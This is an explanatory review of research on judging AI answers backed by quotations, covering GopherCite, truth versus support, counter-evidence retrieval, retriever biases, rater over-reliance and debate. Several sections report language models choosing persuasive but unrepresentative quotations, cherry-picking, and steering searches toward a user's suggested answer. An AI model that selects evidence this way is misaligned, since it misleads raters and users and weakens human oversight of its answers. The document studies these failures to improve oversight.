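# Countermeasures against misleading evidence: counter-evidence retrieval, wider context, source scores and coverage requirements

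## What checking a quotation word for word leaves open

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluent answers to factual questions, but some of those answers are false. Developers therefore pay people, called raters, to judge the answers, both to measure how good a model is and to train it. Few raters can research a medical or legal question from scratch in the few minutes they have, so many systems now give evidence with their answers, either a link to a web page or a short passage copied from one.

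A passage copied word for word can still lead the rater to the wrong verdict. It may come from the one favourable study among ten, or leave out the second half of a finding, which reverses the first. Researchers have worked on four remedies: searching for evidence against the claim, showing more of the source around the quotation, scoring sources for reliability, and requiring an answer to cite every relevant passage.

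The main argument for quotations is that they make a model's claims easier for raters to judge. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained a version of the language model GPT-3 to browse the web and collect references. They argued that judging whether sources support a claim is much easier than judging whether the claim is true. It is also easier to write unambiguous instructions for judging support, so raters agree more often and training needs fewer ratings. But they also warned that rewarding a model when raters find its references convincing gives it an incentive to pick convincing references, whether or not they reflect the evidence fairly.

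### How GopherCite divided the work

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind system built around this kind of evidence. GopherCite sends the user's question to Google Search, and a model with 280 billion parameters reads long stretches of the resulting pages. The model then writes up to 64 candidate answers. Each contains a claim, the title of a document and a quotation from it, in a fixed format with markers that let a program separate the parts. A second model, trained to predict raters' preferences (a reward model), scores the candidates, and the user sees the one with the highest score.

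The model can write its claim in any words, but once a marker opens the quotation, the software can block every token (a word or piece of a word) that does not occur as part of a continuous run of text in the retrieved pages. Without this constraint, the largest model produced perfect quotations about 75% of the time after its first round of fine-tuning. The blocking software was a prototype, so during reinforcement learning Menick and colleagues also penalized the model whenever a quotation failed to match the source or carried the wrong title. An automatic test of whether a quotation appears word for word in the cited source is called a verbatim check.

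The word-for-word check left human raters to decide whether the answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable and on-topic reply, and whether the quotation supported it. To count as support, the evidence had to be "sufficient to convince you that the whole answer is true." On filtered sets of test questions, raters found the best versions' answers both plausible and supported for 80% of short factual questions and 67% of questions that asked for an explanation.

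In the rating task, raters saw the page's title and the quotation, but no web address. The instructions barred them from looking anything up, said that every quotation came from Wikipedia, and told them to assume that Wikipedia is always correct. Shorter evidence counted in an answer's favour. The reward model also received only the chosen quotation, not the full document, because Menick and colleagues wanted its scores to be based on the same material the human users had. These choices are sensible for measuring whether a quotation supports a claim, but they meant that neither the raters nor the reward model had access to the sentence after the quotation.

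Models now usually copy quotations accurately, but the quotations often don't fully support their claims. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked fourteen current models 222 synthetic clinical questions and required a verbatim quotation for every claim. Most models provided one for over 90% of their claims. Claude Opus 5 did so for 98.0%, but its quotations fully supported only 37.1% of its claims, compared with 72–78% for the best models. In a typical failure, a model claims that pregnant patients should start low-dose aspirin from week 12, but the quotation recommends the aspirin without giving a week. Better support was usually available in the guideline sections that Claude Opus 5 had read. When Zhang and colleagues searched those sections for better quotations, the share of supported claims rose to 85.1%.

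A careful rater can catch that sort of failure because the quotation visibly falls short of the claim. Cases where the quotation looks sufficient are harder to catch, and a looser verbatim check lets more of them through. Zhang and colleagues accept exact matches, matches that differ only in capitals or formatting, and quotations with an ellipsis in the middle. In *GRACE* (2026), a dataset on Canadian law, manual inspection showed that a model often joined separate true fragments of a statute and dropped the text between them. Lawyers do this legitimately, for instance by joining the opening words of a provision to the one subparagraph that applies, so the dataset's check has a separate category for assembled quotations. But a check that only tests whether the fragments appear in the source will pass both harmless omissions and those that remove an exception.

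### Supported but not true

Menick and colleagues measured how much "supported" and "true" can differ. They used *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a benchmark of questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing that is literally false about the real world. "No comment" is truthful by this definition, so the benchmark scores separately whether an answer is informative.

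Raters judged the same GopherCite answers in two tasks. In the first, raters saw each answer with its quotation and marked 59.3% both supported and plausible. In the second, raters saw each answer without its quotation, next to trusted correct and incorrect answers from the benchmark, and marked 22.2% both truthful and informative. Evasive answers explain almost none of the difference, because 96.9% of the answers were informative. Only 22.4% were truthful, so at least 36.9% of all the answers (59.3 minus 22.4) were rated supported and plausible but not truthful. The underlying Gopher model, which gave no quotations, scored about the same on the combined measure (21.2%) but was truthful more often, in 31.0% of its answers. This difference came from truthful but uninformative answers such as "No comment", which made up 9.8% of Gopher's answers and 0.2% of GopherCite's.

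When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page that gives the company's slogan. Raters marked the answer plausible and supported. They gave the same marks to its answer that firemen burn houses containing controversial books, which it based on a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

The 59.3% and 22.2% don't show how often quotations fool raters, because the raters' comments suggest that they knew such answers were untrue. They marked these answers as supported even though their instructions said that an answer they knew to be false was not supported. The training examples had not covered slogans and fiction, and raters came to treat "supported" as meaning "the page contains these words". Menick and colleagues point to a deeper problem with the format. Hardly anyone publishes a page explaining that Red Bull does not make wings grow, so the system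 has nothing to quote for a truthful answer. It did better on the myth that people use only a tenth of their brains, because articles debunking it exist. The result shows that support and truth can differ widely on questions chosen to trip a system up, but it doesn't give a rate for ordinary questions.

### Four gaps

Slogans are easy to see through once someone points them out, but this invented example is less obvious. A rater must judge the claim "compound K shortens colds". Twelve passages are relevant: four from trials that report a benefit, six from trials that report none, and two from the website of a company that sells compound K. The AI's answer quotes, word for word, a statement from one of the favourable trials that patients who took the compound recovered sooner. In the next sentence of the trial report, the researchers say that the effect disappeared once they counted the patients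 who had dropped out.

The quotation passes a verbatim check. A rater following GopherCite's instructions would probably tick both boxes, and would have no reason to feel uneasy.

The first problem is selection. The answer presents one trial that found a benefit, although more trials found none. Menick and colleagues describe the same situation, in which a study looks convincing to anyone who does not know that several others failed to replicate it. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) similarly defines cherry-picking as a literally true claim that omits context which would change the impression. Training that rewards persuasive quotations is enough to cause this, even if no one intends it. Nakano and colleagues expected the problem to grow as models become more capable and questions more subjective.

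Missing context is a separate fault. It would remain even if this trial were the only one, because the correction is in the next sentence of the same document. Context is also missing, in a broader sense, when a true passage concerns a different person, place or period than the question does. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding such passages to questions that language models had answered correctly unaided. In 29.3% of cases, the models switched to the wrong answer that the passage suggested. Adding the right passage as well nearly removed the effect. Human raters may be more or less easily misled than the models, but they face the same difficulty because nothing in the quoted words is false.

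If the answer had quoted the seller's website instead, its source would be unreliable, but a verbatim check would not detect this because it tests only whether the quotation matches the page, not whether the page is true. Nakano and colleagues give a real example in which WebGPT, asked whether making a wish in a dream brings success, replied that the power of thought can make wishes come true and supported this with a quotation from a poor source. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, false passages did more damage than out-of-scope ones. They misled the models in 75.4% of cases when shown alone and in 21.0% when shown beside the correct passage.

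The remaining problem is incomplete coverage. An answer could quote one favourable trial and one unfavourable trial, both fairly and from good journals, and the rater would still not learn that four trials were favourable and six unfavourable. GopherCite could offer only one quotation per answer, which made this gap unavoidable for some claims. Menick and colleagues give the example "No US President was ever an AI researcher". Proving this directly would require going through the occupations of every president. Claims about proportions are even harder to support with one quotation.

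Menick and colleagues' main proposal for misleading quotations was to add an adversary, a second AI agent that searches for quotations against the claim. They took the idea from work on debate between AI systems. For compound K, the adversary would need to find only one of the six null trials or the sentence about dropouts. It would also help with negative claims, which could stand as long as it found no counterexample. They did not build the adversary, and did not think it would cover everything. Statistical claims would need stronger protocols, and questions on which society has no consensus would need research of a more social kind.

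They also considered using a list of trusted websites but rejected it as infeasible. Even Wikipedia contains errors and bias, and no list that people could compile would cover every claim of interest. Deciding whether a source is reliable is hard, and they preferred to give the human judge better help with that decision. The compound K case suggests another reason, since a list restricted to medical journals would remove the seller's two passages but keep the misleading quotation.

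### Measuring the evidence and the raters

One shared measure needed to compare remedies is a passage's stance, which is whether it supports a claim, opposes it or does neither. Stance depends on where the passage ends. The quoted sentence about compound K supports the claim on its own but undermines it when read with the next sentence.

Evidence recall is the share of all relevant passages that an answer cites or a search returns. Evidence precision is the share of the cited or returned passages that are relevant. The answer about compound K cites one of the twelve relevant passages, so its recall is about 8% and its precision is 100%. If it cited all four favourable trials, recall would rise to 33% and precision would stay at 100%, even though the answer would cite no opposing evidence. Adding an irrelevant passage to those four, such as one about how chemists make the compound, would lower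 precision to 80%. Neither measure accounts for a passage's stance or reliability, so an answer would have to cite even the seller's website to reach full recall.

Good evidence is useful only if it helps raters reach better verdicts. Raters may over-rely on an AI by accepting its output when it is wrong, or under-rely on it by failing to use its output when it is right. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and argue that how often people agree with an AI cannot reveal either failure. Someone who accepts every output from an accurate system will appear to have good judgment even if they never evaluate the outputs.

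Overall accuracy has the same weakness. Suppose that raters working alone correctly judge 70% of the AI's right answers and 70% of its wrong ones, and that seeing quotations makes them more trusting.

| | AI answer right | AI answer wrong | Overall, if 80 of 100 answers are right | Overall, if 50 of 100 are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters alone | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Raters with quotations | 90% | 40% | 80% | 65% |

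The quotations seem to raise raters' accuracy by ten points on the first set of answers and lower it by five on the second. The raters behave identically in both sets, and only the mix of right and wrong answers differs. Their accuracy on wrong answers has fallen by thirty points, an over-reliance that an average can hide. Testing whether a display protects raters from misleading evidence therefore requires separate figures for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong.

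Experiments that make this split find that plausible improvements often raise trust whether or not the advice is correct. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge used-car prices with AI advice. Some of them also saw what the system had concluded from the photographs and from the specifications separately. People followed the advice more when the two conclusions agreed, although it was correct 75% of the time whether or not the conclusions agreed. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 participants a mixture of correct and incorrect answers to difficult questions. Explanations made people rely more on both kinds, but clickable sources made them rely more on the correct answers and less on the incorrect ones.

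A common way to measure over-reliance is to ask for a person's decision, show them the AI's advice, and ask again, counting switches from a correct decision to incorrect advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that this method cannot detect over-reliance when the first decision already matches the advice. Averages can also hide cases where over-reliance is higher. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, people abandoned a correct answer for incorrect advice in only 1.7% of the possible cases and missed 3.9% of the opportunities to gain from correct advice. When two AI systems agreed on the same wrong answer, over-reliance rose above 10%.

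Asking twice also suits quiz questions better than evidence checking. A rater who has never heard of compound K can only guess at first, so a later change of mind is little evidence about the quotation. The alternative is to have a comparable group of raters judge the same claims without the AI's help and compare accuracy item by item. This costs more, particularly for measuring over-reliance, which matters most here. Only wrong answers can reveal over-reliance, and a set of 100 answers of which 80 are right has only 20 of them.

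## How systems search for evidence against a claim

Menick and colleagues' adversary would find counter-evidence, meaning any passage that makes a claim less likely to be true or limits when it holds. Other researchers have since built and tested most of the parts it would need.

### From an answer to a list of objections

If an AI answers that compound K shortens colds and has no side effects, the system first splits the answer into two claims, because one passage can contradict the first and confirm the second. For example, a trial that found neither shorter colds nor side effects is mixed evidence about the whole answer but clear evidence against the first claim. Each claim must also keep any limits stated in the answer. If the answer was about adults, a trial that found no benefit in children does not contradict it.

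The system then writes search queries. The obvious query is the claim's negation, but negating a claim easily goes wrong. *Contradiction to Consensus* (Biswas and Uzuner, 2026) used a language model to negate every claim, then searched Wikipedia, Google and the medical database PubMed with both versions. In the paper's own examples, the model turned "a deficiency of vitamin B12 increases homocysteine" into the claim that a surplus decreases it, though both could be true. It also turned "5% of perinatal mortality is due to low birth weight" into the claim that 95% is not, which means the same thing. The equivalent mistake for compound K would be to search for "compound K lengthens colds", which none of the six null trials found. A better query uses words those trials would use, such as "no significant difference from placebo".

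When the answer is a name or a date, the system has to search for a different answer or for a page that lists the candidate answers. The negation of the original answer makes a poor query because few pages state, for example, that a couple did not marry in 1999.

Systems send the queries to keyword search, dense retrieval, or both. Keyword search, usually with a formula called BM25, scores a passage by how many of the query's words it contains and gives rare words more weight. Dense retrieval uses a neural network to turn the query and each passage into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and ranks passages by how close their embeddings are to the query's. It can match "colds" to "upper respiratory infections" even though the two share no words.

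A classifier then labels the stance of each passage. In *Negation is Not Semantic*, Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026) found that classifying single sentences instead of whole medical abstracts improved the detection of contradictions 4.8-fold. One opposing sentence has little influence on the label of a long abstract. But single sentences can be hard to interpret: if the correction in the compound K trial mentions only that "the effect" disappeared, a classifier given that sentence alone may not connect it with colds.

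Next, the system removes duplicates, so that one trial with a press release and three news stories doesn't look like five trials. *SCEPTER*, a medical system described in *Too much evidence, too little time* (2026), does this with the cosine similarity of two claims' embeddings, which reaches 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction. It treats claims that score below 0.5 as unrelated, and claims that score 0.8 or more as duplicates, even if they contradict each other. It reports a contradiction only if the score falls between those limits and the claims state incompatible relationships. This seems risky, because "compound K shortens colds" and "compound K does not shorten colds" may well score above 0.8, and the system would then discard a direct contradiction as a duplicate.

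Biswas and Uzuner's method has a different weakness. Their published formula keeps only sentences that exactly one of the two queries returned, so it would drop a sentence relevant enough for both queries to find.

Ranking matters because a rater will probably read only the first few passages. SCEPTER puts contradictions from stronger study designs first. Biswas and Uzuner rank by similarity to the original claim, which could push down the passages that the negated query was meant to find. A good ranking for compound K would probably start with the sentence about dropouts, since it directly undermines the quoted trial, then list the six null trials. The last step is deciding what to tell the rater if the search finds nothing, which depends on how often such searches miss evidence that exists.

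### Why ordinary search returns agreement

Embeddings capture a passage's topic much better than what the passage says about that topic. Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Coverage Under Contradiction* with a benchmark called CoverageBench-Negate. They began with documents that support short factual claims. A language model negated each claim, then rewrote the supporting words in each document to back the negation, leaving the rest unchanged. For example, a statement that a child's white blood cell count "will return to normal" was changed to say that it "often remains elevated". This produced 63,372 pairs of original and edited documents.

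They then ran ordinary searches on each topic and compared the scores of the two versions. The table shows how often each retriever scored the original higher; random scoring would give 50%.

| Retriever | Edits that changed under 2% of the text | All edits |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keyword) | 83.9% | 68.8% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B (dense) | 58.1% | 56.0% |
| Jina v5 small (dense) | 56.3% | 52.2% |

The dense retrievers gave nearly the same score to a passage and its opposite. BM25, a keyword search method, separated them far better, but it favoured the original, so an ordinary keyword search would tend to rank the contradicting version lower. This is probably because the edits removed words that the query shared with the original. If so, a query containing the words an opposing passage would use can make keyword search favour that passage instead.

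A dense retriever can return arguments for the wrong side even when told which side to look for. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (Sparacino, Toni and Dejl, 2026) tested models that accept instructions such as "find statements rejecting" a given claim. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, 39.7% of the retrieved arguments were on the right topic but the wrong side.

Dense retrievers also tend to favour answers that they associate with the question. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2026) tested eight of them on pairs of one-line passages that differed only in the answer. For a question about the citizenship of the politician Mukul Roy, one passage said India and the other said Bulgaria. Both passages address the question, so a retriever that ranked them only on that basis would score the familiar answer higher in about half the pairs. DPR,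 a retriever from 2020, scored it higher in 62.5% of pairs, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B did so in 94.6%.

Retrievers sometimes favoured a passage containing the true and familiar answer, India, even when it did not address the question. In this harder test, passages such as "Mukul Roy died in India" beat the one about Bulgarian citizenship in 36.6% to 65.0% of pairs, depending on the retriever. The bias also appeared on questions with several correct answers, where passages containing an answer familiar to the model tended to outrank those with equally correct but less familiar ones. The percentages come from template sentences, and only from cases where the underlying model already favoured the familiar answer, so they are not rates for everyday searches. The results suggest that retrievers give a common belief an advantage over a recent finding that overturns it.

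That study concerns answers already stored in the retriever. A separate problem occurs when the AI's answer gets into the query. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave ten language models questions about fictional people and events, along with a keyword search over 19 to 29 very short documents. Equal numbers of documents supported the right answer and a wrong one. In some runs, the user suggested the wrong answer, said they were unsure and asked the model to check.

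This polite request had a large effect on some models. Searches by GPT-5.6 Luna became 55.5 percentage points less likely to return any document supporting the right answer, and its accuracy fell by 43.5 points. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the drops were 41.0 and 42.0 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 had no detectable loss. Luna often repeated the suggested name in its queries, and the search engine matched it, so Xiao and Yu can't tell whether the model was looking for confirmation or just copying words from the question. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) studies the tendency to seek confirmation without a search engine, in tasks where models propose a hypothesis and choose how to test it. It also finds the bias in which evidence the models select.

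Other biases make corrections and caveats especially hard to find. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) showed that dense retrievers favour short documents, repeated names, exact word matches and information near the beginning. When a document without the answer combined these features, the retrievers selected the document with the answer less than 10% of the time. A seller's page that keeps repeating "compound K" fits this profile, while the sentence about dropouts is probably deep inside a long trial report.

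Most retrieval datasets test whether a system can find supporting passages, as *MRMR* (2025) points out. A retriever can score well on them without finding a contradiction, so developers have had little reason to notice when retrievers miss contradicting evidence.

### Negated queries and negation filters

Searching with a negated claim as well as the original seems to help a little. Biswas and Uzuner gave the retrieved evidence to five language models, which judged claims from four fact-checking datasets. Accuracy typically rose by a relative 2–10%. In one of the better cases, Llama 70B with evidence from Google went from 55.0% to 60.7% on scientific claims. Accuracy fell for some combinations, such as Llama 405B with Wikipedia on political and social claims, which went from 37.9% to 34.0%. The comparison was with a single search, so some of the gain might come from searching twice rather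 than from negating the claim.

Sahoo and colleagues got much larger gains by filtering the results. They built their system for a task at TREC, an annual evaluation of search systems. The task was to find medical abstracts that support a given sentence and others that contradict it. During development, they compared five designs on *SciFact*, a set of scientific claims with labelled evidence from 5,183 abstracts. They scored each design by mean reciprocal rank. A claim scores 1 if the first correct result is ranked first, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on, and these scores are averaged over all claims.

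| Search method | Negation filter | Score for contradictions | Score for support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword | No | 0.109 | 0.927 |
| Keyword and dense combined | No | 0.385 | 0.859 |
| Dense | Yes | 0.766 | 0.786 |
| Keyword | Yes | 0.750 | 0.810 |
| Dense, with 25 opposing queries | No | 0.023 | 0.988 |

The filter keeps only sentences that contain one of 23 patterns common in clinical writing, such as "no evidence of" or "absence of". A classifier then decides which of the remaining sentences contradict the claim. The filtered designs also examined 1,000 abstracts per claim, while the first two examined 500, so the filter may not be the only reason they did better.

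The table from Sahoo and colleagues doesn't really support their case for keyword search when it comes to finding contradictions. With the filter, dense search scored 0.016 higher than keyword search, a difference of about one claim out of the 64 contradicted ones. Keyword search did better on supporting evidence and took much less computation to run on the 30 million abstracts in the full task, which are good reasons to choose it.

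The design with 25 opposing queries inserted the AI's answer into templates such as "no effect of". It was the worst of the five designs at finding contradictions and the best at finding support. Sahoo and colleagues mainly blame the scoring formula, which subtracted points from passages that the classifier flagged as possibly agreeing in part with the claim. Opposing queries may therefore still be useful, but running many of them wasn't enough in this design.

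A negation filter misses much counter-evidence because it contains no negation, such as "Colds lasted seven days in both groups". One of the contradiction tasks in *MRMR* asks a system to find the rule that a racing car design breaks. If the design's wheelbase is too short, that rule can state the minimum length without using a word like "not". The filter also lets through irrelevant negatives such as "no serious side effects", so the results depend heavily on the classifier.

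### Embeddings trained to recognize stance

Another approach is to retrain the embedding model. Sparacino and colleagues used contrastive training, where each example contains a query, an argument on the requested side and an argument on the wrong side. Training moves the embedding of the first argument closer to the query's and moves the second further away. This cut Qwen3-Embedding-8B's share of wrong-side results from 39.7% to 2% on held-out examples, and from 33.5% to 3.9% on a separate evaluation set.

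But the model became too sensitive to words such as "refutes" and more often returned arguments that took the requested side on a different topic. For example, a search for objections to compound K might return an objection to vitamin C. Sparacino and colleagues call this topical collapse. The share of these off-topic results rose from 5.6% to 12.9% on one validation set, and from 7.5% to 22.6% for an older model, Instructor-XL.

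They reduced the problem by changing the training examples, contrasting the right argument with off-topic arguments as well as wrong-side ones. They also had a language model write wrong-side arguments that closely resembled the right ones, keeping the same facts but presenting them as irrelevant to the claim, so the embedding model couldn't rely on style differences or obvious falsehoods. On the evaluation set, the share of off-topic results from Qwen3-Embedding-8B fell from 11.7% to 7.8%. When the model returned as many arguments as there were correct ones to find, 84.5% of them were correct. Smaller models could not avoid both kinds of error. With BGE-Large, the same changes cut off-topic results from 20.7% to 8.5% but nearly doubled wrong-side results, to 23.2%.

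A common way to improve search is to add a reranker, a slower model that reads the query and each passage together and reorders the results. Here, a reranker that had not been retrained reduced the original Qwen model's wrong-side results only slightly, from 39.7% to 38.5%. It raised the retrained model's wrong-side results from 2% to 35.3%, undoing most of the benefit of retraining.

Adding a little keyword search raised the share of correct results from 69.0% to 72.3% on a small dataset about brain tumours, where matching rare medical terms matters. But wrong-side results increased as the weight on keyword search grew. Sparacino and colleagues describe BM25, a keyword search method, as entirely stance-blind. This is compatible with the results of Abrishamchian and colleagues and of Sahoo and colleagues, because keyword search matches only words. It can help find opposition when the query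 or a later filter supplies the right words, but it cannot follow an instruction to look for opposition.

These tests used collections of arguments already sorted into those for and against particular claims. A search of the web or medical journals returns many passages that take no side, so the gains may be smaller there.

### Searching again with the draft answer

*CounterRefine* (Huang and Deng, 2026) takes a simpler approach to short factual questions. It searches the web and drafts an answer, then searches again with the original question and with the question plus the draft answer. For questions about people, places, dates and numbers, it also searches for the draft answer alone. A language model reads the combined results and decides whether to keep the draft or revise it. A program rejects a revision if the model supplies no evidence for it, or if the revision and the evidence share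 too little wording.

When asked who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018, the system first answered Collin Roesler. The second round of searches found a list of winners with Annick Bricaud for that year, and the system corrected its answer.

On *SimpleQA*, a benchmark of 4,326 short questions, CounterRefine raised the share of correct answers from 63.7% to 67.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 67.3% to 73.1% with GPT-5. With Claude, it changed only 5.6% of answers, correcting 180 wrong ones and making 8 right ones wrong. It required two or three more searches and one more call to the model per question.

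Despite its name, the system uses none of these queries to search for the opposite of the draft, and it is unclear how much they contribute. On 300 questions from another benchmark, *HotpotQA*, searching again with only the original question gave exactly the same scores as the full system, and asking the model to reconsider came within about a point and a half of those scores. That comparison is a weak test of search because each HotpotQA question came with its own small set of paragraphs and the first search could keep up to ten of them, so a second search had little left to find. Huang and Deng ran no such comparison on SimpleQA, where the second round searched the open web and could have made more difference.

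The method probably works best when a page about the wrong answer also reveals the right one, as a list of prizewinners does. Searching for "compound K shortens colds" would more likely return the four favourable trials and the seller's website. A systematic review listing all ten trials would reveal the right answer in the same way as the list of winners, if someone had written one.

### When the search finds nothing

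In the official TREC results, even the leading systems missed most of the contradictions. On the full collection of 30 million abstracts, the system by Sahoo and colleagues had a recall of 14.0% for contradictions, as scored by a language model. The team ranked second at finding contradictions, and the highest recall among the leading entries was 19.4%. Human assessors checked eight entries by a stricter standard. The best had a recall of 10%, and three found no valid contradictions. The same design had looked far more capable on SciFact, which has 5,183 abstracts.

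At that level, an empty result is only weak evidence that no contradicting passage exists. Suppose that 50 of 100 claims each have one contradicting passage in the collection, and that a search finds such a passage 14% of the time. It will find 7 and return nothing for the other 93 claims, 43 of which do have a contradicting passage. An empty result therefore lowers the chance that one exists only from 50% to 46%. If the search found such passages 90% of the time, an empty result would lower the chance to 9%.

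A search agent can also fail to use opposing evidence that the search engine returns. Xiao and Yu recorded separately whether a document appeared in the results and whether the model opened it. When the user suggested a wrong answer, Qwen3-Next became 9.5 points less likely to get opposing documents in its results but 32.5 points less likely to open one. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GLM-5 found and opened opposing documents about as often as before, but their accuracy fell by 15.2 and 21.2 points, so better retrieval would do little for these two models.

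Sometimes there is no counter-evidence to find, as with the Red Bull slogan or a failed trial that nobody published. So a system that finds no evidence against a claim should not report to a rater that none exists. It would be more honest to list the queries and collections it used, the number of passages it examined, and how often the same method finds known counter-evidence in tests. Researchers can also estimate what a particular search missed.

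### Weak and manufactured objections

A system that searches hard for evidence against a claim will also return many results that don't contradict it. In the TREC evaluation, Sahoo and colleagues' system had a precision of only 6.6% for contradictions, so a rater would spend most of their time on abstracts it had wrongly identified as contradicting the claim.

The few correct answers that CounterRefine changed to wrong ones show how plausible bad evidence can be. The system had the correct date for the boxer Manny Pacquiao's wedding, May 10, 1999, but changed the year to 2000 because of an inaccurate timeline. Asked who appointed a Chief Justice of India in 1977, it replaced the president, who made the appointment, with the prime minister, whose government was behind it. The system's program accepted both revisions. It checks whether an answer matches the evidence, which doesn't help when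 the evidence is wrong or answers a slightly different question.

Even deciding whether two statements conflict is difficult. Abrishamchian and colleagues used a second language model to review their negated claims. Its judgments of whether a claim and its negation could both be true matched the first model's only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Two human annotators accepted 90% and 78% of a sample as contradictions.

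One safeguard is to act on an objection only if it meets certain conditions. The search agent in *Self-Correcting Long-Horizon Search Agents via Tree-Structured Memory* (2026) replaces an earlier finding only if the contradicting evidence has the same scope and better support. Under the first condition, a trial of compound K for influenza would not count against a claim about colds. The second condition makes sense when software changes an answer automatically, but it may be too strict for choosing what to show a rater. A single well-run null trial is worth showing even if there are several favourable ones, though weak objections can mislead raters too.

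A system told to argue against a claim may also make up evidence. Xiao and Yu come closest to testing this, though they didn't measure whether any model invented evidence. In the runs where the user had suggested a wrong answer, they told some models to search for evidence against the models' own leading hypothesis before answering. Accuracy rose by 23.0 points for Qwen3-Next and 30.1 points for GLM-5. It fell by 10.5 points for MiniMax M2.5, even though that model opened documents supporting the right answer more often. MiniMax M2.5 may have already reached the right answer and then abandoned it because of the instruction. The results for individual models are exploratory.

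A verbatim check would catch quotations invented by either the adversary or the AI it opposes, but it would not stop the adversary from cherry-picking. If ten good trials found that a drug works and one small trial did not, an adversary that must always produce an objection will quote the small trial accurately and pass the check.

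## What happens when raters see evidence on both sides

Once a system has found counter-evidence, it can show the rater a two-sided display, which presents the case for a claim alongside the case against it. The simplest version shows passages copied from the sources and sorted by stance. For compound K, it would list the four favourable trials in one column and the six null trials in another. Alternatively, an AI can read those passages and write a short argument for each side. In a debate, the two sides also answer each other, so the opponent of compound K can point out that the favourable quotation stops just before the sentence about dropouts.

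Written arguments are quicker to read than a stack of passages, but the rater has to rely on the AI's account of the evidence. Debate should correct some of this, because each side has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. That works only if a false claim is harder to defend than to refute, and experiments with human judges have produced mixed results on whether it is.

### One explanation or two

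Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested AI-written arguments on 80 crowdworkers. They used 200 claims, half of them true, that other crowdworkers had written from Wikipedia to fool people. Checking each claim required at least two separate Wikipedia sentences. Each worker judged 20 claims as true or false, using one of five displays.

GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, wrote the explanations from ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search had returned for each claim. When it wrote a single explanation, its verdict was right for 78% of the claims. The table shows the workers' accuracy on the claims it got right and on the rest.

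| What the workers saw | GPT-3.5's verdict right | GPT-3.5's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61% | 49% |
| Ten retrieved passages | 79% | 54% |
| One explanation, with GPT-3.5's verdict | 87% | 35% |
| Two explanations, one for each side | 73% | 56% |
| Ten passages and one explanation | 87% | 43% |

Workers relied too much on GPT-3.5's explanations. When GPT-3.5 was wrong, workers who read its explanation did much worse than workers who had no help. Showing explanations for both sides removed this over-reliance, but accuracy on the claims that GPT-3.5 had judged correctly fell by 14 points, because workers no longer had a verdict to copy and sometimes chose the wrong side.

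So whether two explanations are better than one depends on how often the AI is wrong. If the accuracies in the table stayed the same, two explanations would be better only when the AI was right less than 60% of the time, and plain passages would be better than one explanation when it was right less than about 70% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right more often than that, which is why workers with one explanation scored about the same overall (74%) as workers with passages (73%), even though the explanation made them less accurate when the AI's verdict was wrong.

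Two explanations were not significantly better than passages in either column. Each worker saw only about four claims that GPT-3.5 had got wrong, so the study can't reliably detect small differences. The retrieved passages were not strictly a two-sided display, since nobody had sorted them by stance.

Workers took longer per claim with passages (2.53 minutes) than with one explanation (1.01 minutes), and they took 2.7 minutes with both. Si and colleagues show the time for two explanations only in a chart and don't give the exact number.

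Workers who saw two explanations most often said that they had picked the more convincing one (41.8% of the reasons they gave). This method failed when GPT-3.5 made up facts. For the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins, GPT-3.5 wrote a supporting explanation that attributed the third-place ranking to Wikipedia and an opposing one that ranked him fifth. Fifth was correct, but a worker who saw only these two paragraphs could not tell which was right. If GPT-3.5 had been required to quote the sentence giving Torre's rank, a verbatim check would probably have caught the invention.

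### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

In a debate, the other side could have challenged Torre's invented ranking. Early experiments with debate were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) asked people who knew a long text to write one convincing argument for the right answer to a question and another for a wrong answer. Judges who had not read the full text saw both arguments, but these did not help them answer. A follow-up the same year, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added a round of counter-arguments, and judges still did about as well without any arguments as with them.

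*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) got a better result with longer debates and practised debaters. Its 19 participants, most of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. The questions were about science fiction stories of about 28,000 characters. Two debaters, one defending the right answer and one a wrong answer, could read the story, but the judge could not. In each turn a debater could write 750 characters, up to 250 of them in quotations. The interface highlighted verbatim quotations in yellow, so the judge knew they came from the story.

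In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge had a single adviser, who argued for the right answer in half the sessions and the wrong one in the other half. The adviser could write and quote twice as much per turn as each debater, so the judge received the same amount of text per round in both conditions. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of the human debates and 74% of the sessions with a human adviser. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancy.

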